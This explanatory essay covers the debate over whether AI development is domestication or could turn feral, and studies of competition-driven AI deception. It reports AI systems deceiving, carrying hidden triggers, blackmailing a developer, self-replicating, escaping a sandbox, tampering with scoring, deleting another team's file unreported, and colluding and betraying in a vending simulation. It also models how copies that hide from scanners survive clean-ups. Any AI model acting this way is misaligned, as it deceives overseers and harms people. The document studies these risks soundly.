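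Hendrycks proposed several countermeasures and thought none was enough alone. Developers could train an AI to consult a simulated "moral parliament", in which delegates for different ethical theories bargain and vote. They could add an artificial conscience (a separate module that blocks harmful actions) and inspect models' internals for signs of deception. Governments could regulate AI, and cooperative AIs could band together against those that exploit others, much as Goertzel and Pitt had suggested. But Hendrycks warned that selection would work against such constraints. A perfect lie detector, for example, would favor AIs that sincerely believed their harmful plans were safe.

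### Domestication as an answer

In *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Boudry and Friederich accepted that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but thought that this settled little, because dog breeding meets them too. They used the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space", which treats evolution by natural selection as a matter of degree. Godfrey-Smith compares populations along several dimensions, including copying fidelity, to see how closely they resemble the clearest cases. AI development differs from typical evolution in the wild on several of the other dimensions.

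| | Typical evolution in the wild | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| New variants | Small, mostly random changes | Often deliberate changes, including completely new designs |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many sources, including competitors |
| Selection | By survival and reproduction | By people who can foresee some of the effects |

Foresight matters most in Boudry and Friederich's account. Engineers who partly understand a system can predict what a change will do, and they can reject a variant because they dislike how it behaves. They called this domestication. A HumanProgress essay defines domestication by control over reproduction. People usually kill dogs that attack humans, or at least stop them from breeding, so dogs have become less aggressive. By this definition, house cats are only partly domesticated, and a population becomes feral when it escapes and reproduces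 without human control.

The same distinction between blind and directed change appears in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), a mathematical model of AI development. It separates Darwinian evolution, which selects among existing variants, from Lamarckian evolution, in which successors inherit what their predecessors learned, and from changes that agents direct themselves. In the model, the number of variants per generation has a cost and an optimum. That fits a breeder, who can weigh that cost and choose the number, but nobody makes this choice for a feral population.

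If customers and regulators want obedient AI, even fierce competition between companies could make AI more obedient. Boudry and Friederich compared AI to aviation and nuclear energy, which are also risky. Aviation suits their argument well because crashes are public and frighten customers away. The analogy is weaker for harms that customers don't notice or that fall on other people.

Domestication therefore counts against premise 2 of the objection (that successors inherit the difference) only while people control reproduction. Boudry and Friederich agreed with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs reproducing without supervision would be a grave danger.

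### Breeders, ecosystems and Tierra

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). By evolvable AI they meant systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. In the abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, they distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, as in domestication, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment, as in feral populations.

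They considered this kind of evolution a more important milestone than AGI because a replicator can be dangerous without being intelligent. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives their example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals far more complex than itself.

Their evidence about ecosystems came partly from Tierra, a program that the biologist Tom Ray wrote in 1990. adaptivesoftware, in *The artificial life lesson*, recounts that Ray got the idea as a graduate student at Harvard, when a stranger from MIT's AI laboratory told him that a computer program could copy itself. Ray immediately thought of adding mutation. In Tierra, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time, and nobody gave them a goal. The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology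 into a new phase of evolution* describes what followed:

1. Parasites evolved that skipped the expensive parts of copying and took what they needed from neighboring programs.
2. The hosts evolved resistance.
3. Hyperparasites appeared, which lived off the parasites.
4. Cooperative programs evolved, and cheats then invaded them.

Tierra is good evidence that unsupervised copying can produce exploitation without intelligence or malice. It is much weaker evidence about present AI companies, which decide what to copy and test it before release. According to Müller and colleagues, the closest link between Tierra and these companies is research on self-improving agents.

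### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, improves coding agents. It selects an agent from an archive, uses a language model to produce a changed version, and tests that version on a set of problems. Agents that do well on the tests are more likely to be selected for further changes. Because the agents write code, this process can also make them better at producing successors.

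Müller and colleagues thought such systems were "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, disagreed because people had chosen the tests. The agents advanced by fixing software bugs and solving programming exercises, and none reproduced outside the experiment. The Brighter Side reports that the PNAS paper also described current self-improvement as confined to sandboxes (closed test environments).

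Boudry was right that this is breeding. But a breeder who only sets the tests has less control than one who designs each change, because anything the tests miss can vary freely. Control therefore depends largely on whether people can keep writing adequate tests. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes a method that lets self-improving agents keep improving past the "evaluation ceiling" where they often get stuck. Such an agent may also become too capable for its designers to judge what else about it has changed.

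The two sides also drew opposite conclusions from the fact that developers share improvements. Boudry and Friederich argued that selection weakens when lines of descent mix. Müller and colleagues compared sharing to the way bacteria pass resistance genes to one another, which speeds up their evolution. Both can be right, because if every company copies a useful module, no company's model gains an advantage over the others, but the module spreads through all of them. A module that made AIs harder to control could spread the same way.

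### Many breeders in a race

Müller and colleagues objected that Boudry and Friederich had assumed a single center of control. Once a developer publishes the parameters of an open-weights model, anyone can copy and modify it, so users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Müller and colleagues thought this looked "less like husbandry and more like ecology".

Boudry answered that domestication has usually had many breeders. Many farmers bred medieval crops without a central program, and dog breeders wanted everything from poodles to guard dogs. If people select AIs for many purposes, a single selfish type is less likely to take over.

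This is a good reply about traits on which breeders disagree, but competing companies all want AI that is cheap to run and helps them beat their rivals. If 100 companies give their AIs 100 different personalities but each always keeps the version that makes it grow fastest, the variety of personalities does not slow the spread of whatever produces growth.

Domesticated AI can therefore still serve companies in a harmful race. An obedient AI does what its owner wants, and an owner under pressure may want it to cut safety spending, replace workers or reinvest every dollar. Neither Dafoe's value erosion nor the companies without people that Critch and Krueger described requires disobedient AI. Selection would act on the owners, and premise 4 of the objection would still hold unless something restrained them. Domestication is a better answer to Hendrycks's fear of AI with selfish drives than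 to the objection to many AGIs.

The exchange about engagement raises the same issue. Müller and colleagues pointed out that selection continues after a company releases a docile model. Online platforms may favor versions that hold users' attention or evade filters, and attackers may favor versions that attack well. Boudry replied that people still do the breeding, just as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. He argued that calling such an AI selfish would be like claiming that poodle genes manipulate humans by making poodles fluffy.

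Boudry's distinction helps a regulator decide whom to restrain, since companies, unlike genes, are subject to the law. It is less reassuring about the outcome, because a company that would lose its customers without an addictive product may keep selling one even though its managers would prefer not to. Experiments on models trained to win customers or votes test whether competition has this effect.

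### Selecting for intelligence

Farmers have bred cows for milk and maize for size, and neither trait helps an organism escape. Müller and colleagues argued that AI is different because developers select for cognitive ability, which an AI could also use to deceive people and avoid control. Developers would therefore become less able to control AI as they succeeded in breeding it for ability.

Boudry replied that becoming more capable does not make an AI want to dominate. Programmers have improved chess computers for decades, and the machines now far outplay any grandmaster but are no harder to control. He thought a drive for self-preservation had to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

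Others expect such behavior from instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to keep operating and gain resources. Boudry and Friederich left this idea outside the scope of their paper. In a later Quillette article, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry wrote that the idea rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. If those assumptions are right, domestication would have to remove drives that arise without a history of selection.

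Chess computers are also a limited test because they can only choose chess moves. An agent that can write software and use the internet has many more ways to evade control. Boudry's example shows that greater ability need not create a bad motive, but Müller and colleagues need only the weaker claim that the same rare failure does more damage in a more capable system.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, added that breeders would have to judge complex AIs by their behavior, because they could not fully understand how the systems work. Behavioral tests can easily miss rare failures. If a system fails disastrously in one task in a million, a test with 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of revealing the problem. If the same system performed a billion tasks a day, it would fail about 1,000 times a day.

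Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, granted that this was probably true and carried some risk, but said that breeders had worked the same way for millennia, producing good dogs without knowing any genetics. However, a hidden fault in one dog endangers a few people, while every copy of an AI model can have the same fault. Dog breeding is better evidence that people can produce a docile temperament than that they can rule out a rare disaster.

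### Apparent deception

The PNAS paper said that current models already show "deceptive competence" and hidden triggers that survive safety training. It argued that this makes it hard for the people selecting models to tell which ones are safe. Boudry thought it was premature to call this deception, because language models learn from human writing and so produce a plausible villain when a scenario suggests one, just as they will declare love in a romantic story.

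He also considered whether deception helps a model spread. Selection would favor deceptive models only if they left more successors than honest ones over many generations. But companies that find deceptive behavior retrain the model to remove it, and newer models score better on alignment tests. He saw this as domestication working properly.

Müller and colleagues replied in July that deception gives an AI leverage over people whether the deception evolved or came from training. They cited a report of an AI agent that had blackmailed a software developer. Boudry replied that a moth with false eyes on its wings deceives in a real sense, because the trick helps its genes spread, whereas a deployed model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. But he admitted that an AI's convincing imitation of a deceptive person can be worrying enough.

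What retraining selects for matters more than the dispute about the word. If every model caught deceiving testers is removed, testers will see less deception, but the total falls only if the surviving models are honest and not just better at hiding it. Hendrycks had compared this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software reduced emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. Better test scores could therefore reflect either the successful domestication Boudry describes or the selection for concealment Hendrycks describes.

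Boudry's claim that a model's future does not depend on fooling people is also too strong. If users prefer flattering answers and developers train the next model on users' ratings, flattery helps determine what the next model is like, even if the current model has no interest in the result.

### Imperfect containment

Müller and colleagues warned that a partly successful attempt to control evolving AI would favor the systems best able to evade it, much as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. Suppose a million feral copies of an AI are running, and 100 of them have an inherited change that hides them from scanners. Defenders delete 99.9% of the ordinary copies and none of the hidden ones. The survivors all multiply at the same rate until there are a million copies again, and the defenders repeat the clean-up.

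| | Ordinary copies | Hidden copies | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first clean-up | 999,900 | 100 | 0.01% |
| After the first clean-up | about 1,000 | 100 | about 9% |
| After growing back to a million | about 909,000 | about 91,000 | about 9% |
| After the second clean-up | about 900 | about 91,000 | about 99% |

The first clean-up deletes more than 99.8% of all copies, but the second leaves about 80 times as many survivors. This difference depends on copies inheriting the ability to hide. If the first survivors were merely lucky, the same scanner would work just as well the second time.

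Boudry accepted the argument and thought that feral AIs would probably appear someday, by accident or through malice, but he did not expect them to destroy civilization. He reasoned that the makers of computer viruses and the people who defend against them have competed for decades without a catastrophe, that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and that docile AIs could help hunt the feral ones. He thought feral AIs could win permanently only if one of them improved itself too fast for anyone to respond.

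Boudry and Friederich count most computer viruses as only a marginal case of natural selection, because they spread without mutating, which weakens the comparison with AI. Parasites may also be the wrong comparison, since a parasite needs its host. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research instead emphasizes that AI and humanity use some of the same resources, which would make them competitors. Organisms can also harm others without attacking them, as early cyanobacteria did when they filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the planet uninhabitable for older organisms.

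Boudry acknowledged that humans had driven many large animals to extinction, but noted that feral AIs would face domesticated AIs and not just slower-witted prey. This is again the hope that many AIs can restrain one another, and it is more plausible here than in a race for growth because others can easily recognize a feral AI that breaks into computers as an offender. The defenders would still need to be about as capable as the feral AIs, and somebody would have to pay for them.

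A reader of Boudry's essay suggested another reason for optimism, which is that feral AIs might start out docile. Feral dogs keep many traits that breeders gave their ancestors, and are still more likely to lick people than to bite them. Inherited docility would slow the change in AIs, but perhaps not for long if their generations lasted hours instead of years.

### How close the danger is

According to The Brighter Side, the April paper acknowledged that no known agent could fully replicate itself and that AI still depended on people to maintain it. In July, Müller and colleagues cited a 2025 study in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly asked to, and a 2026 study in which models broke into other computers and installed copies of themselves there without authorization. Müller and colleagues did not attribute this behavior to evolution, but said it made a transition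 to an ecosystem possible.

A reader of Boudry's later essay cited an incident in which an AI agent system running on OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reader thought this had already erased the boundary between domesticated and feral AI. The incident is evidence against Boudry's picture of models that simply wait for instructions. But escaping while pursuing a task does not make an agent part of an evolving population. The agent would also have to leave copies that differ from one another in ways that affect which copies last.

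Müller and colleagues asked in April whether the world was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the ancestors of the virus behind COVID-19 had evolved in the wild for a very long time, while AI had always been under human control. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that people knew the routes by which new diseases arise and could have regulated them more strictly before the pandemic.

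### Agreement and what would settle the rest

Both sides think uncontrolled reproduction of AI would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Müller and colleagues also want human approval before an AI can deploy itself, records of which models inherit which components, and regular tests for deception. They recommend "gating" replication by keeping it under centralized human control, and their institute has stated that this control must be absolute and complete. Control that strict would have to bind every developer in every country, so it would need the kind of global agreement or singleton that Bostrom described.

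They defended early regulation with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry answered that precaution can also do harm, citing opposition to Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop meant to prevent vitamin A deficiency. He accepted that a risk of irreversible catastrophe might justify stricter rules, but wanted biologists and psychologists to help judge whether AI poses such a risk. His objection is stronger against broad limits on AI development than against the ban he supports, since few useful products need to reproduce without permission.

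Rana and Singh wrote in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026) that regulators cannot apply the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They proposed an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine the whole system around a model as well as the model.

A useful measurement would be the average number of lasting copies that each unsupervised copy makes before someone deletes it. If that number is 0.9, the population shrinks and eventually dies out. If it is 1.1, the population grows more than a hundredfold in 50 generations. Growth alone would show that containment had failed. Müller and colleagues would have strong evidence of an ecosystem if investigators also found inherited differences that nobody had chosen and that made some copies spread faster.

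For AIs that stay under human control, researchers could compare the rates of deception in routine tests and in actual use over several generations of models. If Boudry is right that retraining works, both rates should fall. If the rate fell only in tests, developers would be breeding AIs that are better at passing tests. Researchers could also check whether more capable models from the same developer need stronger restrictions to prevent equally serious violations, as Müller and colleagues would expect.

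## What competition has done to AI behaviour and company commitments, 2025 and 2026

Selecting AI systems for good behavior works only if developers and their customers want good behavior more than an advantage over rivals. Since 2025, researchers have tested how language models behave when success depends on winning customers or outselling competitors. Over the same period, leading AI companies have stated in their safety policies what they may do if rivals are less careful.

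### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, borrowed Alexander's name for competition that pushes everyone to give up something they value. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. The experiment had four steps:

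1. The model writes two messages about the same product, candidate or story, under instructions to stay truthful.
2. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, plays 20 people with different personalities. Each comments on both messages and picks one.
3. The researchers train the model on the message that most of the 20 preferred. In a version called text feedback, the model also learns to predict the audience's comments.
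4. The trained and original models write about new products, candidates and stories. The simulated audience chooses between them, and GPT-4o checks the messages for falsehoods and other harms.

Text feedback had these results:

| Task | Model | Contests won against the original model | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
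| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behavior. With these included, harm rose in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell by more than a quarter while the model won more contests.

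The abstract reports relative increases, which make the effect look larger. The 188.6% rise in disinformation it cites is Qwen's change from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3-point gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%.

The Llama model trained with text feedback would have kept nearly all of its advantage in sales without the additional misleading pitches. In 1,000 contests, it won about 59 more than an even split but wrote only about three more misleading pitches than before. Falsehood could matter more on social media, where Qwen won about 75 more contests than an even split and wrote about 31 more false posts.

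The simulated audience also never finds out that it was misled. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. A real buyer could return the case or leave a bad review. El and Zou did show sales pitches to human readers, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). These results do not show whether people liked the false claims or would have bought from the same seller twice.

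Competition gives a company a stronger reason to train its model this way, but a company without competitors could do the same, since the method only requires an audience to please.

### Markets without special training

*Toolflation* (2026) tested ordinary models in a market without first training them to win. AI agents acting as sellers wrote descriptions of real software tools, such as programs that collect data from Amazon, and buyer agents chose among the tools by reading the descriptions. The sellers' instructions were neutral, and a misleading claim harmed the buyer by leaving it with unanswered questions. The sellers still distorted the market, severely with one of the models.

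It is less clear whether deception helps an agent win. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bidding against one another had a deception rate above 84% without being prompted to deceive. When the instructions explicitly allowed deception, GPT-5's bids became more deceptive but win rates did not improve. In bidding over several rounds, one group of strong models won 80% of the time when the instructions did not mention deception and 66% when the instructions allowed it. *Evolving Deception* nevertheless concludes that deception wins once agents can adapt through repeated interaction. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) cites earlier work in which manipulation gave language models an advantage in negotiations with one another. Selection can favor deception only in markets where it helps agents win, and these results suggest that this depends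 a great deal on the market's rules.

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) proposes changing a marketplace's rules instead of the models. The marketplace operator would penalize sellers' reputations in a way that makes honesty profitable, even if the operator cannot check every claim. This would restrain sellers as long as the operator does not earn more by tolerating deception.

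Bad behavior can also spread between agents that are not competing. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The cheating carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents that had seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

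Vaid's agents passed on a habit just by leaving their work where others could read it. Deleting the agent that started the habit would not have removed it. Successors can therefore inherit differences, as premise 2 of the objection to many AGIs states, without the copying or retraining that people usually associate with that premise.

### Agents that run competing businesses

Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, runs a test called Vending-Bench in which models manage a simulated vending machine business. In the second version, each model started with $500. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of just over $8,000 across five runs, and Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500. In "Arena" mode, several models run machines at the same location and compete for customers.

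Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an Arena test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. All three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

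Each owner has an incentive to undercut the others. If the three machines together sell 300 bottles a day at $2.15 and share the customers equally, each owner makes a daily profit of $65. If one owner cuts the price by a cent and every customer switches to that machine, its daily profit rises to $192 until the others respond.

Sol deceived its rivals, but customers gained, because the agreement would have kept prices high. Sol still finished behind Claude Opus 5, which had the highest average balance, $11,182.

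*AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that misconduct is more pronounced in the Arena, where models compete, than when a model runs a business alone. Some increase is almost inevitable, because an agent working alone has no rivals to fix prices with or betray. The models also knew they were in a simulation, and might behave differently with real money. The Arena shows that current models will collude and break promises under competition, but it does not test selection, because the richest agents do not produce more agents like themselves.

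### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Competition can lead companies to change their commitments, even if their models behave well. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level, which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

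Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. The last condition limits how much OpenAI could lower its safeguards, but the weaker the rival's safeguards are, the further OpenAI's could fall. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 8 on a ten-point scale and the rival's scored 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective. If the rival then fell to 1, OpenAI could fall to 2. The condition about overall risk might stop this much sooner, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* keeps the Preparedness Framework in use.

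Anthropic explained more fully why it would not act alone. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). It replaced that policy in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. If one developer paused while others went ahead, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough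 to prepare for.

It still makes some promises that depend on its competitors. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, which could replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead |
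| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying as needed |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table does not cover the situation most relevant to the objection, in which a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in situations the table does not cover, but it does not promise to.

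The policy commits Anthropic to maintain or improve its current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and it does not allow the company to drop existing protections whenever a rival does. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by citing the risks other developers create anyway, it must publish a comparison with its competitors. If the decision relies heavily on that argument, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve it.

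The blogger thezvi criticized Anthropic in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* for abandoning earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Competition was one reason for the change. Another was that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated it, thought such specific commitments had been a mistake.

Even so, the new policy is direct evidence of the pressure that Dafoe called value erosion. Anthropic wants to be careful, but concluded that it could not promise to be much more careful than its rivals. The change in its promise does not prove that its actual safeguards have become weaker.

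Its conditional promises resemble the programs that did well in Axelrod's tournaments, which cooperated with others that cooperated. If every developer made the second promise in the table and could verify the others' safeguards, all of them could be careful without losing ground to each other. But the promise never takes effect if none of them can obtain strong evidence about the others, so private information can block this arrangement as it can other bargains between rivals.

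### The case that competition improves alignment

Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that pressure to release new models has given companies strong reasons to make them better behaved. His main example is Petri, an auditing agent that puts a model through realistic conversations and tries to provoke deception, flattery, sabotage and other misconduct. A second model scores the results. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said this gave developers an alignment score they could work to improve. During 2025, scores for misaligned behavior fell sharply at Anthropic, and Google and OpenAI also made significant progress, but Rinehart calls xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, "a different story altogether".

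Rinehart draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that societies learn what is safe largely by trying things and correcting mistakes. On this view, stopping AI development would also stop people from learning how to control it. Rinehart acknowledges that alignment may not keep pace with much more capable models.

Alignment improved while companies competed, but competition may not have caused the improvement. Companies might have worked on alignment out of fear of regulation or because their staff cared about it. xAI competed in the same market and did not follow the trend, so competition alone does not determine the result. Developers who work to improve an audit score can also end up training models to pass the audit rather than to be aligned. Hendrycks illustrated this danger with Volkswagen's diesel cars, which reduced their emissions only during tests.

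*Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* argues that aligned AI could become the competitive choice if customers pay for reliable decisions. It compares this to solar and wind power, which were once expensive but became cheaper than fossil fuels in many places through research, government policy and large-scale production. It also notes that almost all leading developers already train their models with human feedback, even though it is an imperfect alignment technique. But El and Zou also trained models on an audience's preferences, and those preferences sometimes rewarded falsehood, so this kind of training can make a model more helpful and less honest at the same time.

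Another argument does not require any single AI to be well aligned. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), a user consults several AIs with different flaws, and their rivalry can give the user the full benefit of a perfectly aligned one. The main condition is that some weighted average of the AIs' goals comes close to the user's:

*U* ≈ *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ,

where *U* measures what the user wants, each *U*ᵢ measures what one AI wants, and the weights are not negative and add up to one. For example, someone might want advice that gives equal weight to speed and safety. One adviser that cares only about speed and another that cares only about safety would meet the condition. Two advisers that both want the user to spend as much as possible would not, because every average of their goals has the same bias. If competition pushes all AIs toward the same bias, adding more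 of them does not help. The model also concerns the quality of advice, and not what happens when some AIs accumulate resources faster than others.

### What the spread in cheating rates can show

If buyers reward honesty, the market should favor honest AI over time. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published figures that can be used to start to test this. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system and crossing a boundary the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

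| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Open-weights models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), which is also the source of the figures for Grok and Claude.

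These figures show that competition does not force every developer to sell a model that cheats. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest models available, and it hardly ever cheated in this test. But we can't tell from the figures whether buyers reward honesty. The cheating rate can also vary widely within a single company. Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%.

To find out what buyers reward, researchers would need to know which models gained customers afterward. For example, three models might start with equal shares of use and cheat in 1%, 10% and 60% of runs, for an average of about 24%. If use of the most honest model then grows by half, use of the middle one stays the same and use of the worst falls by half, the average drops to about 14%. If use of the worst model grows by half and use of the most honest one falls by half, the same starting spread leads to an average of about 34%.

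Buyers also could not have responded to Gray Swan's figures before December, though they may have noticed cheating themselves. They have an obvious reason to avoid an agent that only pretends to finish its work, but less reason to avoid one that finishes it by harming someone else, as with the deleted file, which belonged to another team. Even if buyers punish the first kind of cheating, competition could have no effect on the second, or could encourage it.

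A low rate on one test also doesn't guarantee a low rate on others. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model that performed best in Gray Swan's test, attempted forbidden attacks more often than OpenAI's previous models.

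### Agreements to slow down and antitrust law

If buyers do not reward caution enough, developers could agree among themselves to be careful. Felstead (2025) proposed joint testing, shared information and pooled resources in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, but warned that US antitrust law might deter companies from cooperating. Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that harm customers, such as the price floor that Sol proposed to the other vending agents.

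In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. On September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press).

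Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies on September 18. They argued that customers get less for their money when companies agree to develop AI more slowly than competition would require. They did not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for an exemption. Their lead lawyer also argued that private agreements among powerful, profit-seeking companies were a dangerous way to control AI.

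These are allegations, and public statements of support are not necessarily a binding agreement. Amodei had expected the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that safety work did not have to wait for an exemption or new laws. Political support for a waiver looked weak. President Trump rejected calls for regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let the companies collaborate under an antitrust exemption.

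Regulators could also reduce the legal risk without a formal exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt*, several antitrust experts asked regulators to restore "safe harbors", which are published rules on what kinds of collaboration will not get companies into trouble. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which generally opposes regulation, asked for safe harbors specifically for work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

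Antitrust safe harbors could make it much easier for AI companies to share test results or warn one another about attacks. They would help less with an agreement to limit growth, which is needed to answer the objection to many AGIs but is close to what antitrust law exists to prevent. An agreement made under an American exemption also would not bind Chinese developers, and the Trump administration wants American companies to stay ahead of them.

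### From rival companies to rival AGIs

A few years are too short to reveal slow selection. In the earlier example of two groups of AGIs that grow 8% and 10% a year, the slower group's share of the total falls only from 50% to about 48.6% in three years. If careful AI companies are losing ground at that rate, nobody could distinguish the loss from the industry's ordinary fluctuations. The companies that revised their safety policies were changing their plans under pressure, which can happen much faster than selection.

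The companies also face restraints that might not apply to AGIs. They need human customers, employees and investors, who can object to their behaviour. Courts can punish them, and governments can close them down. If AGIs came to own companies and trade mainly with one another, most of these people would lose their leverage. Evidence from today's companies could therefore understate the danger. It could also overstate it, because these companies began with limited knowledge of how to control AI, and capable AGIs might be able to verify one another's promises more easily.

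Markets with AI agents on both sides, like the one in *Toolflation*, are closer to the world the objection describes. A seller there succeeds by persuading another AI agent, and a person may never read the claim that won the sale. But people still own those agents and bear the losses from their mistakes, so they have a reason to replace a buying agent that is easy to fool.

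## Whether good values can hold their own after alignment: the debate of 2025 and 2026

Owners can replace a badly behaved AI agent only while they control it. In 2025 and 2026, several writers asked whether competition could erode what people value even if developers solved the control problem, so that every AGI faithfully did what its owner wanted.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) that people could lose their influence over the world without any AI seizing power. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI fills these roles, that need disappears. A loss of influence in one area can also cause losses in others. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. Kulveit and colleagues thought the process could become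 irreversible even if AI improved only gradually.

Carlsmith saw a more basic problem behind such worries. In a public talk in San Francisco in July 2025, he asked whether goodness can compete, and suggested that even perfectly aligned AGIs might lose if good goals are themselves a handicap.

### Labor and the values that direct it

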